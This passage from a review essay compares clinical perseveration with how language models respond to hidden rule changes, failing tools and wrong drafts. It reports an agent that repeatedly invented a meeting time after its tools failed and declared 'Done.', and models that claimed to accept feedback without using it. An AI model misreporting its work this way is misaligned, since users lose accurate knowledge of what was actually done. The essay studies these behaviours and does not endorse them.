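The 18 patients with frontal damage made more errors than healthy people in the first condition but not in the second. The 23 patients taking medication for Parkinson's disease showed the reverse pattern. The 26 patients with Parkinson's disease who had not yet started medication did worse than healthy people in both conditions.

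Ordinary card sorting would not separate these groups. Owen and colleagues note that in earlier studies, patients with Parkinson's disease who failed such shifts often described elaborate but mistaken strategies, which does not sound like simple persistence.

The experiment is good evidence that frontal patients have trouble shifting away from the old feature. Owen and colleagues interpret this as a failure of inhibition, but the experiment does not show that inhibition is the cause. A patient with normal inhibition could make the same errors if the old rule were unusually strong or the new one unusually weak, as the next two explanations propose.

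#### Lingering activation

Cohen and Dehaene (1998), in *Competition between Past and Present*, examined the spoken errors of patients with brain damage. A patient's wrong word was often one they had said earlier, and such a match became less likely with more trials in between.

One proposed explanation for perseveration is that a response leaves some activity behind in the system that produced it. In a healthy brain, the next word or picture produces a signal strong enough to override this activity. If damage weakens that signal, the leftover activity makes the patient repeat the earlier response. Under this explanation, patients can perseverate without any special difficulty with suppression. It suits recurrent perseveration, such as calling a watch a pen after naming a pen, better than it suits persistence with an abstract rule.

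In *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia*, Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015) repeatedly asked 21 stroke patients to match words or pictures to items from a small set of related things, so that the right answer on one trial became a wrong option on the next. Repetition made performance worse only in patients with prefrontal damage. Leftover activity from earlier trials may therefore impair performance most when a patient also has trouble choosing between competing options. If so, leftover activity and failed inhibition are complementary explanations.

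#### A strong habit and a weak active memory

In *Active versus Latent Representations*, Morton and Munakata (2002) built a neural network that reproduced children's behaviour on the card sort. The network has two forms of memory. Sorting by colour strengthens the connections that lead to colour sorting, which leaves a latent trace, or habit. Following the new rule depends on active memory, which is activity that the network must sustain. In the version that represented younger children, this activity was too weak to overcome the habit. Stronger activity allowed the network to switch rules, as older children do.

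The model also explains why a child can answer a question about the new rule and then break it. A question about where rabbits go mentions only shape, so even a weak memory of the shape rule is enough to answer it. A card with a red rabbit also shows colour, which triggers the habit of sorting by colour.

Munakata and Yerys (2001) tested this idea in *All Together Now* by asking questions that mentioned both features, such as where a red rabbit should go in the shape game. Children did about as badly on these questions as on the sorting. This result counts against the view that the children fully know the rule but cannot control their hands. Their knowledge may be strong enough to answer an easy question but not a hard one.

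#### Goal neglect

John Duncan and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe*, described people who understood and remembered an instruction but did not act on it. Participants watched two streams of letters and numbers and read out the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant they should read from the right, and a minus sign from the left. Some ignored the sign, even though they could explain what it meant. This was common in patients with frontal damage and also occurred in healthy people with low scores on tests of reasoning.

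Someone who ignores the sign and keeps reading from the same side may remember the instruction to switch but no longer use it to guide the task. This looks like perseveration, even though the person may have no particular tendency to stick with the original side. Duncan and colleagues found that this neglect was most likely when the task was new, feedback was weak and participants had to satisfy several requirements at once.

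### What the explanations predict

The explanations differ on what should happen when someone corrects the patient in words, or when the patient has repeated the old response more often. Some of the entries below are inferences from the explanations, not predictions their proposers made.

| Explanation | Effect of a verbal correction | Effect of more repetitions of the old response |
|---|---|---|
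| Failed inhibition | The patient may understand it and still make the old response | More perseveration, because a stronger response is harder to suppress |
| Lingering activation | It helps if it strengthens the signal for the new response; repeating the old word could do harm | More perseveration soon afterwards, fading as other responses come in between |
| Strong habit, weak active memory | It helps while the patient keeps it active, so a reminder just before each response should work best | More perseveration, because the habit gets stronger |
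| Learned irrelevance | "Incorrect" is not enough; the correction has to direct attention to the ignored feature | Little effect in itself; the time spent ignoring the other feature matters more |
| Goal neglect | The patient can repeat it without acting on it; a prompt at the moment of action should help | Little effect; the number of other things to keep in mind matters more |

The warnings in the study by Stuss and colleagues fit the explanations based on weak active memory and goal neglect, because they came when the patient needed to change. But they do not rule out failed inhibition, since a clear announcement that the old rule has ended could also make it easier to suppress.

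Three of the five explanations predict that practising the old response will make perseveration worse. But in Grant and Berg's original experiment, healthy participants perseverated less when they had to sort more cards correctly before each rule change.

The four studies in Manoussaki (2002), *Cognitive mechanisms underlying perseveration on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, changed the rule after 5 or 15 correct cards in a row, and the first study also used the standard 10. In both studies that tested healthy people, those participants made a smaller percentage of perseverative errors with runs of 15 than with runs of 5.

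The results for patients were mixed. In the first study, the 20 people with brain injuries perseverated more after runs of 15 than after runs of 10, as the traditional view predicts. When Manoussaki excluded those who never completed a category, the pattern resembled that of the healthy group. The exclusion makes sense because someone who never completes a run has not had the extra practice, but it also removes some of the most severely affected patients. A second study of 20 patients with head injuries found no difference between short and long runs. A third, which included 16 patients with traumatic brain injury and four with Korsakoff's disease, a memory disorder, used only unambiguous cards and again found less perseveration after longer runs.

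Manoussaki's explanation is that short runs leave people unsure what the rule was, so they cannot tell what "incorrect" means. After 15 correct cards, an error is a clear sign that the rule has changed. Animals show something similar in the overtraining reversal effect, in which extra practice on the original choice can make the reversal easier. Nilsson and colleagues report one explanation, that long training may teach the animal which features to attend to.

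These findings do not show that habits are harmless, because more practice in card sorting strengthens the old response but also makes the task clearer, and these effects work against each other. Measurement is also a problem, since longer runs in a fixed-size deck allow fewer rule changes and therefore fewer chances to perseverate. The findings and the case of the three-year-olds who got stuck after a single card do rule out the claim that perseveration always increases with the number of repetitions.

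Manoussaki also tested whether people perseverate because feedback has little emotional effect on them. She measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in 26 people with no neurological history after each "right" and "wrong". Those who perseverated most did not show weaker responses. The study was small, however, and patients might respond differently.

### Treatments

Clinicians have no well-established general cure for perseveration. A study by Stuss and colleagues suggests that announcing a change could help some patients, but it tested this only within one session. They did not know whether patients could learn to prompt themselves, or whether any benefit would carry over to daily life. Some studies of people with schizophrenia found that instruction in card sorting had a lasting effect, and in one, hearing the three rules improved the results of 62% of those who had done poorly. Stuss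 and colleagues did not expect the same of patients with frontal damage.

Medication may help with one part of the problem. In the study by Owen and colleagues, unmedicated Parkinson's patients had trouble leaving the old feature, but those taking L-dopa, which raises dopamine levels, did not. Both groups had trouble with the feature they had learned to ignore. However, the study compared different patients rather than the same patients before and after treatment. The medicated group also had more severe symptoms. This makes its better result on the first condition more striking, but its difficulty with the second harder to interpret.

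The most influential evidence on preventing repeated errors comes from people with amnesia. In *When Implicit Learning Fails*, Baddeley and Wilson (1994) taught lists of words to 16 amnesic patients and to groups of healthy younger and older adults. In one condition, participants guessed a word from its first two letters, such as QU. After some wrong guesses, the examiner gave them the correct word, such as "quote", and they wrote it down. In the other condition, called errorless learning, the examiner gave the letters and the word together, so participants could not guess wrongly. Later, participants saw the letters again and tried to produce the word.

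All 16 amnesic patients learned more when they made no errors, while the healthy groups benefited much less. Baddeley and Wilson explained this with two kinds of memory. Saying a word makes it easier to say again, even for someone who does not consciously remember saying it. Remembering that the word was wrong requires conscious memory, which amnesia damages. An amnesic patient who guesses "queen" and hears that the answer is "quote" may therefore keep the tendency to say "queen" and lose the correction.

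This explains how correction can fail even when inhibition is intact, and why the same treatment might not suit every patient who repeats an error. Many of the frontal patients in the card-sorting study could state the possible rules, and Duncan's participants could explain the instruction they ignored, so neither group had simply forgotten what to do.

Errorless learning does not help with every task, even for people with memory problems. Evans and colleagues (2000) compared it with trial and error across nine experiments. It worked better than trial and error when a cue could prompt the answer, such as the first letter of a name patients had learned. It did not help them learn routes or program an electronic organiser, tasks that required them to recall new associations deliberately. Patients with more severe amnesia tended to benefit more.

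The method also depends on a teacher who knows the right answer and can supply it before the learner responds. A teacher can do this with a list of names, but less easily with an unfamiliar problem. The method is also designed to keep wrong responses from forming, whereas in card sorting and reversal learning the old response was correct when the person or animal learned it. When the correct response changes, a teacher could prevent the first error only by announcing the change in advance.

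## Language models on tests where the rule changes without warning

Researchers can adapt card sorting and reversal learning tests for language models with few changes. They describe the cards or options in text, the model replies with a number or letter, and a program adds the outcome to the context before the next trial. When the rule changes, the model has to work out the new one from this record of its earlier choices and their outcomes.

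### Card sorting with and without reasoning

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested three models released in 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 Pro and Claude-3.5 Sonnet, on a 64-card version of the Wisconsin test. As in the clinical test, the rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. The models received the cards either as pictures or as text. They either had to answer immediately or first wrote out their reasoning, including a guess at the current rule.

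When given text descriptions, the models completed an average of 0.3 to 0.5 categories if they answered immediately and 4.6 to 5.0 if they reasoned first, compared with 4.7 for 30 healthy adults. The models probably weren't just remembering a famous test, because the results were similar when Hao and colleagues replaced the cards with invented planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons.

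When the models answered immediately, some runs showed clear perseveration. Claude averaged 15.9 perseverative errors with text, but the reported mean and spread for categories imply that five of its ten runs completed one category and the other five completed none. A run that completes no category never reaches a rule change, so it can't contain a perseverative error. The other five runs must therefore have averaged about 32 such errors each in the roughly 48 cards that remained, which means Claude kept following the old rule on about two thirds of the cards after the rule changed. With pictures and immediate answers, the models made fewer perseverative errors, but only because they rarely learned a first rule.

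de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, got much worse results from six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models sorted 102 cards described in text and could reply only with the number of an option. The researchers excluded written reasoning because they wanted a fair comparison with people, who sort quickly and without much deliberation. The models got 27% to 44% of the cards right, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Between 31% and 50% of their answers followed the previous rule, and this share did not fall as they saw more cards under the new one.

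These models may not have been perseverating in the clinical sense. Their accuracy didn't improve with practice on a rule, so they may never have learned the rule they appeared to be stuck on. The rule changed every 10 to 15 cards whether or not the model had learned it, and with four options, random choices would match the old rule about a quarter of the time.

The instructions may also have lowered the scores. Of the three wordings that de Langis and colleagues print, only one mentions that the rule may change. One printed example is labelled as sorting by count but matches two yellow triangles with four green triangles, which is sorting by shape. Small changes in wording can affect scores a lot on this test. When Hao and colleagues removed a sentence saying that the rule would never combine several features, Gemini fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, even with reasoning.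 Claude fell only from 5.0 to 4.7.

Newer models that reason before answering can match people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten of them and 11 people. The rule changed after five correct cards in a row, and the instructions explained that "incorrect" meant either a mistake or a new rule. The score for each rule was five divided by the number of cards needed to complete it. Even a perfect player would usually score below 1, because the first card after a change is usually wrong. On the easier text version, GPT-5 averaged 0.85. People averaged 0.82, or 0.86 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models could.

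Some reasoning models still did badly. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.23 on the same version, and once feedback had ruled out at least one rule, it followed a rejected rule on 73% of its turns. GLM 4.5V scored 0.77 with three possible rules but 0.31 when the researchers added a fourth, the background colour of the card. Its rate of following rejected rules rose from 2% to 68%. Some models also did worse with pictures than with text. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.84 with text and 0.11 with pictures, while GPT-5 scored about the same with both.

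Haznitrama and colleagues also tried adding automatic notes to each turn, listing which features the model's recent choices had matched and whether each choice was correct. The model could have worked out everything in the notes from its record. The notes seemed to help most on the harder picture version, although the average gain there fell just short of statistical significance.

### Why the card-sorting results disagree

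The best explanation for the disagreement is that some models could reason before answering and others couldn't. Hao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they compared the same models on the same cards with and without reasoning. The other two studies differ from theirs in models, instructions and timing, so comparing the studies can't separate those effects.

Some of the remaining difference comes from scoring. Hao and colleagues counted every error that followed the previous rule, including the first one after a change, which a player could avoid only by luck. Claude made 6.3 such errors with text and reasoning while completing five categories, so four or five of them were probably unavoidable. Haznitrama and colleagues started counting only once feedback had ruled out a rule, and GPT-5's rate by that measure was zero. Both figures could therefore describe nearly perfect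 play.

Comparisons with people also differ between studies. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reported that people made fewer perseverative errors than other errors, while all the models except DeepSeek made more. But the people tested by Hao and colleagues showed the same pattern as those models, averaging 6.9 perseverative errors and 2.8 other errors.

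Hao and colleagues also asked the models to role-play someone with poor inhibition. Claude completed 1.5 categories, down from 5.0. Its perseverative errors doubled to 12.8, but its other errors rose much more, from 2.0 to 18.7. This did not match the pattern in Milner's frontal patients, who made more perseverative errors but about the usual number of others.

### Reversal learning with unreliable feedback

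In card sorting, "incorrect" always means the choice was wrong. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) used a harder kind of feedback, in which a good choice sometimes loses. Models chose between two planets, E and V, and each choice won or lost 100 gold coins. At first, E won 80% of the time and V 20%. In a second state both won half the time, and in a third V won 80% of the time and E 20%.

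The state changed once at least seven of the model's last ten choices in that state had matched a target option, normally the better one, or after 16 trials if that never happened. The three states followed a regular cycle under the fixed schedule, while under the random schedule the next state could be either of the other two. Each model completed 200 runs of 250 trials under each schedule. Its prompt included all its earlier choices and outcomes, and a warning that the better planet might change several times and could still lose. The model could answer only E or V.

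Wang and colleagues measured how often a chooser switches options right after a loss (the lose-shift rate) and how many trials in a row it keeps choosing the previously better option after a change (the perseveration length).

| Chooser | Schedule | Lose-shift rate | Perseveration length (trials) | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 118 |
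| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 131 |
| Humans | Reference data | 0.495 | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time, but they responded much less to losses than people did. DeepSeek switched after fewer than 4% of its losses. Under the fixed schedule it won only 84 of 250 trials, while choosing at random would win about 125. Persistence is especially harmful in this task because a state ends soon after the player settles on the right option but can last 16 trials if the player keeps choosing the wrong one.

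A chooser need not match the human lose-shift rate. When feedback is unreliable, a good option will sometimes lose by chance, and switching after every loss would mean abandoning it each time. People switch more often when feedback is reliable. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) reports that in a task where the right choice always won, people switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%. Still, a rate of 3.5% is hard to defend in a game whose instructions warn that the better option may change.

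No state lasts more than 16 trials, so DeepSeek's average perseveration length of 19.6 trials must include streaks that continued into a later state, where the old choice may have been right again. The figure therefore measures how long DeepSeek kept making the same choice, whether or not it was correct.

The way perseveration is defined may also help to explain why all three models perseverated longer under the random schedule but won more often. Under that schedule, planet E could be better than V, then tie with it, then be better again. A model that stayed with E throughout would count as perseverating even though it was right to stay. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the models responded to unpredictability by committing more firmly to a choice.

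### What the fitted learning rates mean

Wang and colleagues also fitted a standard learning model to each sequence of choices. It gives each option a value between −1 and 1, starting at 0. A win moves the value of the chosen option towards 1 and a loss moves it towards −1. Wins and losses have separate learning rates. After a loss, the new value is

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \eta\,(-1 - Q)$$

where $Q$ is the old value and $\eta$ is the loss learning rate, the fraction of the remaining distance to −1 that the value moves.

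Suppose an option has a value of 0.6 after several wins and then starts to lose every time, while the other option stays at 0. After $n$ losses its value is

$$Q_n = -1 + 1.6\,(1-\eta)^n$$

and the preference flips when this falls below 0. The table uses the loss learning rates fitted to the models under the random schedule and to the human data.

| Chooser | Loss learning rate | Value after 1 loss | Value after 4 losses | Losses until preference flips |
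|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.030 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.112 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.259 | 0.19 | −0.52 | 2 |
| Humans | 0.755 | −0.61 | −0.99 | 1 |

Gemini's preference flips after half as many losses as GPT-5.2's, yet the two models had almost the same lose-shift rate. This is because of another parameter, how consistently a model or person picks the higher-valued option, which was high in all three models and low in people. Gemini learns more from a loss than GPT-5.2 does, but it still picks the old option fairly consistently while even a small preference for it remains. With the fitted values, the chance of repeating the option after the first loss in the example is about 98% for DeepSeek, 95% for GPT-5.2, 83% for Gemini and 31% for people.

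In a second version of the learning model, a loss on one option can raise the value of the other, which makes sense when one planet tends to be good while the other is bad. The learning rates for losses are lower in this version, but the result in the example is similar. The preference switches after 18 losses for DeepSeek, 4 for GPT-5.2 and 1 for people.

These rates summarise behaviour, not a mechanism inside the models. A language model reads its whole list of outcomes on every trial, so it need not store a running value for each planet. Wang and colleagues caution that a fitted rate can also reflect other processes, such as noticing that the odds have changed. They suggest having a model that neglects losses explain what each loss implies, and having one that dismisses the alternative evaluate it on every trial. They didn't test either remedy, and the one-letter format prevented the written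 reasoning that helped so much in card sorting.

A model that predicts choices well may also behave differently when it makes the choices itself. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on human choices from 160 experiments. In a task with one reversal after 50 trials, Centaur predicted a simulated learner's next choice better than the original Llama did. But when Centaur performed the task itself, it never reversed its choices in some runs, and in others it wavered between the options as if choosing at random. The original Llama behaved more like the learner.

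Such a gap can arise because most choices in a reversal task repeat the previous one. Even a rule that always predicts a repeat will usually be right, and it will be wrong mainly when the learner switches, which is what the task is designed to measure. In card sorting, which was not part of its extra training, Centaur made substantially more perseverative errors than people.

### Tools that stop working without notice

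An agent can face the same problem when a tool fails and another would do the job. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests this situation. In its main version, an agent handled requests to schedule meetings and had three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All the tools did the same job and took the same inputs, but only one group worked at any moment. Calls to the others returned only a failure signal. The group that worked changed without notice, while the tool descriptions stayed the same.

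In every session, group A worked for the first 15 turns, and then group B worked. After turn 40, Ye split each session into three copies with identical histories. In one copy the working group went back to A, in another it moved to C, which had never worked before, and in the third B kept working. The third copy was a control for what the agent would have done without a change. Ye later split each copy again in the same way, for a total of 90 turns. Four models each completed 16 sets of sessions.

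The table compares the control with the move to group C. The first two columns show what share of the agent's calls to the three groups went to the working group.

| Model | Share without a change | Share after the move to C | Turns that never tried C | Turns that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 40% | 34% | 66% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 70% | 23% | 57% | 39% |
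| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 17% | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 25% | 13% | 87% |

The models departed from ideal behaviour in two main ways. In what Ye calls the concentration profile, an agent commits to one group and keeps calling it after it fails. DeepSeek often did this. In the retention profile, an agent finds the working group but keeps calling the old ones as well. GPT-5.5 typically did this, and it usually completed the task but made many unnecessary calls. In the control, where nothing changed, only about half of GPT-5.5's calls went to the working group, so the extra calls were not simply a reaction to the change.

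Only the concentration profile looks like clinical perseveration, and only if the agent had first settled on the old group. Ye checked whether it had by looking at the last five turns before the move to C. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of 16 sessions and Gemini in 10. In those sessions, nearly every later turn that missed C went back to B. MiMo had settled on B in only two sessions, so most of its failures reflect trouble learning which group worked in the first place.

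One DeepSeek session shows how a user could miss the problem. The agent chose group A at the start and kept calling its tools through the changes to B and C. On the first turn after the change to C, it called two tools from A, noted "All failed", took a possible time from a tool meant for comparing time zones, and drafted an email proposing that time. It ended the turn with the message "Done." It repeated this routine for the next 24 turns, changing only the names and dates.

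In two other settings, diagnosing faults in online services and managing cloud storage, Ye's tool descriptions presented the same tools either as rival providers or as parts of one service. Agents called fewer groups per turn when the tools appeared to be rivals. For GPT-5.5 in the storage setting, the average fell from all five groups to about one. An agent that believes each tool supplies different information has good reason to call them all. Gemini also narrowed its choice in the storage setting, but usually to a group that did not work.

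### The prompt that raised accuracy

Ye then added instructions to stick with the tool that had most recently succeeded, to "switch immediately to a different tool group the moment it fails", and to avoid mixing groups in one turn. GPT-5.5's accuracy score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. The scores of the two weaker models rose only slightly, from 0.13 to 0.15 for MiMo and from 0.25 to 0.32 for Gemini. MiMo also became more likely to miss a new working group altogether.

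GPT-5.5 improved less than its score suggests, because the score multiplies the share of calls to the working group across all the changes in a session. An agent that calls the working group and one other on every turn has a share of one half, so after two changes it scores 0.25, even if it completes every task. GPT-5.5 had rarely missed the working group before, so much of its gain came from dropping redundant calls, as the prompt instructed. The prompt also eliminated the misses that remained after a move to a new group.

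DeepSeek's gain is better evidence that a prompt can reduce perseveration. In one session with the added instructions, it had been using only group B when the working group changed to C. Within a single turn it tried B, then A, then C, and it used only C after that. On one sequence of changes, 9 of its 16 sessions without the instructions ended with at most a fifth of calls going to the working group, compared with none of its sessions with the instructions.

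The two profiles do not seem to depend on the agent software. Ye repeated part of the test with different software and found the same pattern in the three models tested, although with only four sessions per model. In six sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved like GPT-5.5 when the working group was new, but switched almost completely when an old group started working again.

### Hidden changes and explicit corrections

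A hidden-change test requires a model both to notice that something has changed and to act on it. A model that keeps choosing planet E after three losses may have failed to notice the reversal, or may have attributed the losses to chance. These explanations are less plausible for the scheduling agent that repeats "September 19, 2026", because the error message identifies the fault. A poor score on a hidden-change test therefore can't show that a model would ignore a clear correction.

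A good score on a card-sorting test doesn't show that a model would follow a user's correction. The feedback in card sorting is always true, and nothing else in the context contradicts it. A user's correction may be wrong, and it may conflict with a tool's output, an earlier instruction or something the model learned in training. These tests reward switching whenever the feedback is negative, so they don't measure whether a model can tell a good correction from a bad one.

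Ye came closest to testing an explicit correction by replacing the bare failure signal with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 called fewer groups per turn, but its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. DeepSeek's accuracy stayed at about 0.35, and two of its four sessions scored almost zero with either kind of message. These results suggest that vague feedback was not the only obstacle, but they come from only five sessions with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek. The message was also a weak correction, because "temporarily" gives an agent a reason to try the same tool again later and the message did not name a working tool.

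The successful prompt came before any failure and gave the agent a general policy for responding to one, so it was not a correction either. To separate these kinds of help, Stuss and colleagues first named the possible rules to their patients and later announced each change as it happened. A similar experiment with agents could compare a bare failure, an announcement that the working group had changed, and a message naming the new group. No model in these studies was told the new rule or tool when the change happened, so the studies don't show how often a model follows a correction that gives it the answer.

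## Experiments that tell the model its earlier answer was wrong

A model may fail a hidden-change test because it did not detect the change. Researchers can rule out this explanation by putting a failed attempt in the context, telling the model the attempt is wrong, and asking for another. They can then compare the result with a fresh attempt at the same problem.

### Wrong drafts in the context

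Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, made this comparison with 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition math problems, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about code, and an arithmetic puzzle. In the fresh condition, the model saw only the problem. In the other condition, it also saw one or two wrong solutions, and had to check each one step by step and judge it "correct" or "incorrect" before writing a full solution.

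The wrong drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so the mistakes were plausible, but the model being tested was often shown another model's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that these three models had got right at least twice and wrong at least twice. This left 10 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, and each model attempted each problem 16 times.

With one wrong draft in the context, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% correct to 17.5%. The eight open models lost between 13 and 34 percentage points. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, a difference of one answer in 160, but it lost about 6 points on the 2025 AIME problems and on those from another 2025 competition. Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 5 points. These Gemini figures need some caution because the two models have identical scores in all three conditions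 on AIME 2025, which suggests a copying error.

Sampling more answers did not offset the effect of a wrong draft. Given five attempts at an AIME 2024 problem, GPT-OSS-20B got at least one right 83% of the time when starting fresh, but 40% of the time with the wrong draft in its context. The model also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own answers without any correction, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts improved.

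### What the new answers inherit

A lower score shows that a model made more mistakes, but not whether it repeated earlier ones. To test whether the new answers resembled the old ones, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. Each solution can be written as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where the branches meet. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of nodes that must be added, removed or relabeled to turn one tree into the other.

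Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the wrong draft is 8 × 4 − 6 + 2, which makes 28. Changing one operation gives 8 × 4 − 6 − 2, which makes 24, so this solution is one edit away. The solution (6 × 8) ÷ (4 − 2) also makes 24 but has a different structure, so it takes several edits to reach.

Cheng and colleagues measured how far each wrong draft was from the model's fresh answers and from the answers it wrote after seeing the draft. The fresh answers are needed as a baseline because any two attempts at the same puzzle have something in common. The answers written after seeing the draft were significantly closer to it. The original prompt included a sentence allowing the models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but removing that sentence made little difference.

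A short distance means that the model kept much of the draft's approach. The answer can still be right, as the example shows. Keeping the approach is more like sticking to a failed plan than repeating a failed answer, so the closest clinical type is stuck-in-set perseveration. The match is imperfect because the plan often came from another model.

### Recognising an error and escaping it

In the experiment described so far, the model was not told that the draft was wrong, and the prompt allowed it to adopt the draft's answer if it judged the draft correct. Adopting a wrong answer on that basis would be a failure of checking rather than perseveration.

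Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at two other conditions. In one, the prompt repeatedly labelled the draft as incorrect and warned the model not to copy its final answer. For the other, they selected the runs from the original experiment in which the model had itself given the verdict "incorrect". They did this for six open models but not for GPT-5 or Gemini. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 with one wrong draft.

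| Model | Fresh attempt | Draft to check | Draft labelled wrong | Draft the model judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 76.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |

(The last figure for Qwen3-8B covers nine of the ten problems. Its fresh score on those nine was 61.8%.)

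With the label, all six models still did worse than on a fresh attempt. NVIDIA's two Nemotron models lost the least, about 7 points each. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it, both on this set and on the other three mathematics sets.

The models differed most when they had found the error themselves. Both Nemotron models then scored higher than they did on a fresh attempt on all four mathematics sets. Even after correctly rejecting a draft, GPT-OSS-20B remained about 23 points below its fresh score on three of the four sets, and about 20 points below on GPQA, the set of hard science questions.

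Selecting runs in this way favours the models, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, because a run that finds the error is more likely to be good in other respects or to involve an easier problem. Selection may therefore explain part of the Nemotron models' advantage over fresh attempts. The shortfall of GPT-OSS-20B is stronger evidence because it appeared despite this bias.

Zelazo's three-year-olds showed a similar gap when they pointed to the correct tray and then put the card in the wrong one. But a model's verdict, like the scheduling agent's apology, is only output text and does not commit the model to a different approach.

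The size of the gap also depends on the instructions. When Cheng and colleagues removed the request to check the draft and give a verdict, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 17.5% to 41.3% on AIME 2024 and from 18.8% to 46.6% on AIME 2025, where its fresh score was 51.9%. Much of this model's loss in mathematics therefore came from combining a wrong draft with a request to check it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that checking can hurt by making the response longer. However, Nemotron-32B scored higher on GPQA with the request (49.4%) than without it (39.4%).

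### Feedback that explains the mistake

A label that only marks an answer as wrong leaves the model to work out the mistake. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained each mistake without revealing the correct answer. The solver was correcting its own answers, all of which stayed in its context along with the feedback.

The ceiling for each task was the accuracy a solver would reach by using all the feedback. It was below 100% where some of the feedback was poor. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15 to 25 percentage points below the ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

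Performance also depended on how familiar the task was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to a perfect score on five-digit multiplication, both with and without extended reasoning. When models had to treat the numbers as base 16, none got more than 20% right after ten rounds of feedback.

To find out why some questions remained unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, read the attempts and the feedback. It classed an error as resistance if the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver failed to use it. For Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning, the strongest solver, the results were:

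| Task | Resisted feedback | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU Pro | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's classifications in a sample. But the percentages can be based on very few errors, and those for GPQA could come from just six errors out of seven. "Resistance" may also be too strong a word. A solver that tries to follow the feedback on a competition problem and makes another mistake has failed to use the feedback, but has not necessarily held on to its old answer.

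The solver may sometimes have been right to resist. In one example that Jiang and colleagues print, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama-4-Scout answered wheat, citing the work of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, and gave the same answer after feedback with a hint towards a different cereal. Historians commonly trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico.

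#### Possible causes of resistance

Jiang and colleagues found that neither how familiar the material was nor how complex the reasoning was explained the resistance. They saw no consistent difference between questions about subjects with many Wikipedia page views and questions about subjects with few, and Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit.

They also tested confidence, and their conclusion changed. An earlier version of the study measured it by the average probability that the model gave to each piece of its answer, and found no link with resistance. The published version by Jiang and colleagues used a different measure, semantic entropy, and did find one. To calculate semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers to the same question and group them by meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

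$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more. Feedback brought greater relative improvement where entropy was higher, so a model was harder to correct when it would have given the same answer nearly every time.

This finding complicates the comparison with perseveration. A model that gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample would probably give it in a fresh run too, so it may be making the same error from scratch instead of carrying it over from its earlier answer.

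The models' responses to the feedback poorly predicted whether they would use it. More than 95% of the time, they claimed to understand the feedback and said they were willing to change their view, including when they then failed to apply the correction.

### Tools that fail while another route stays open

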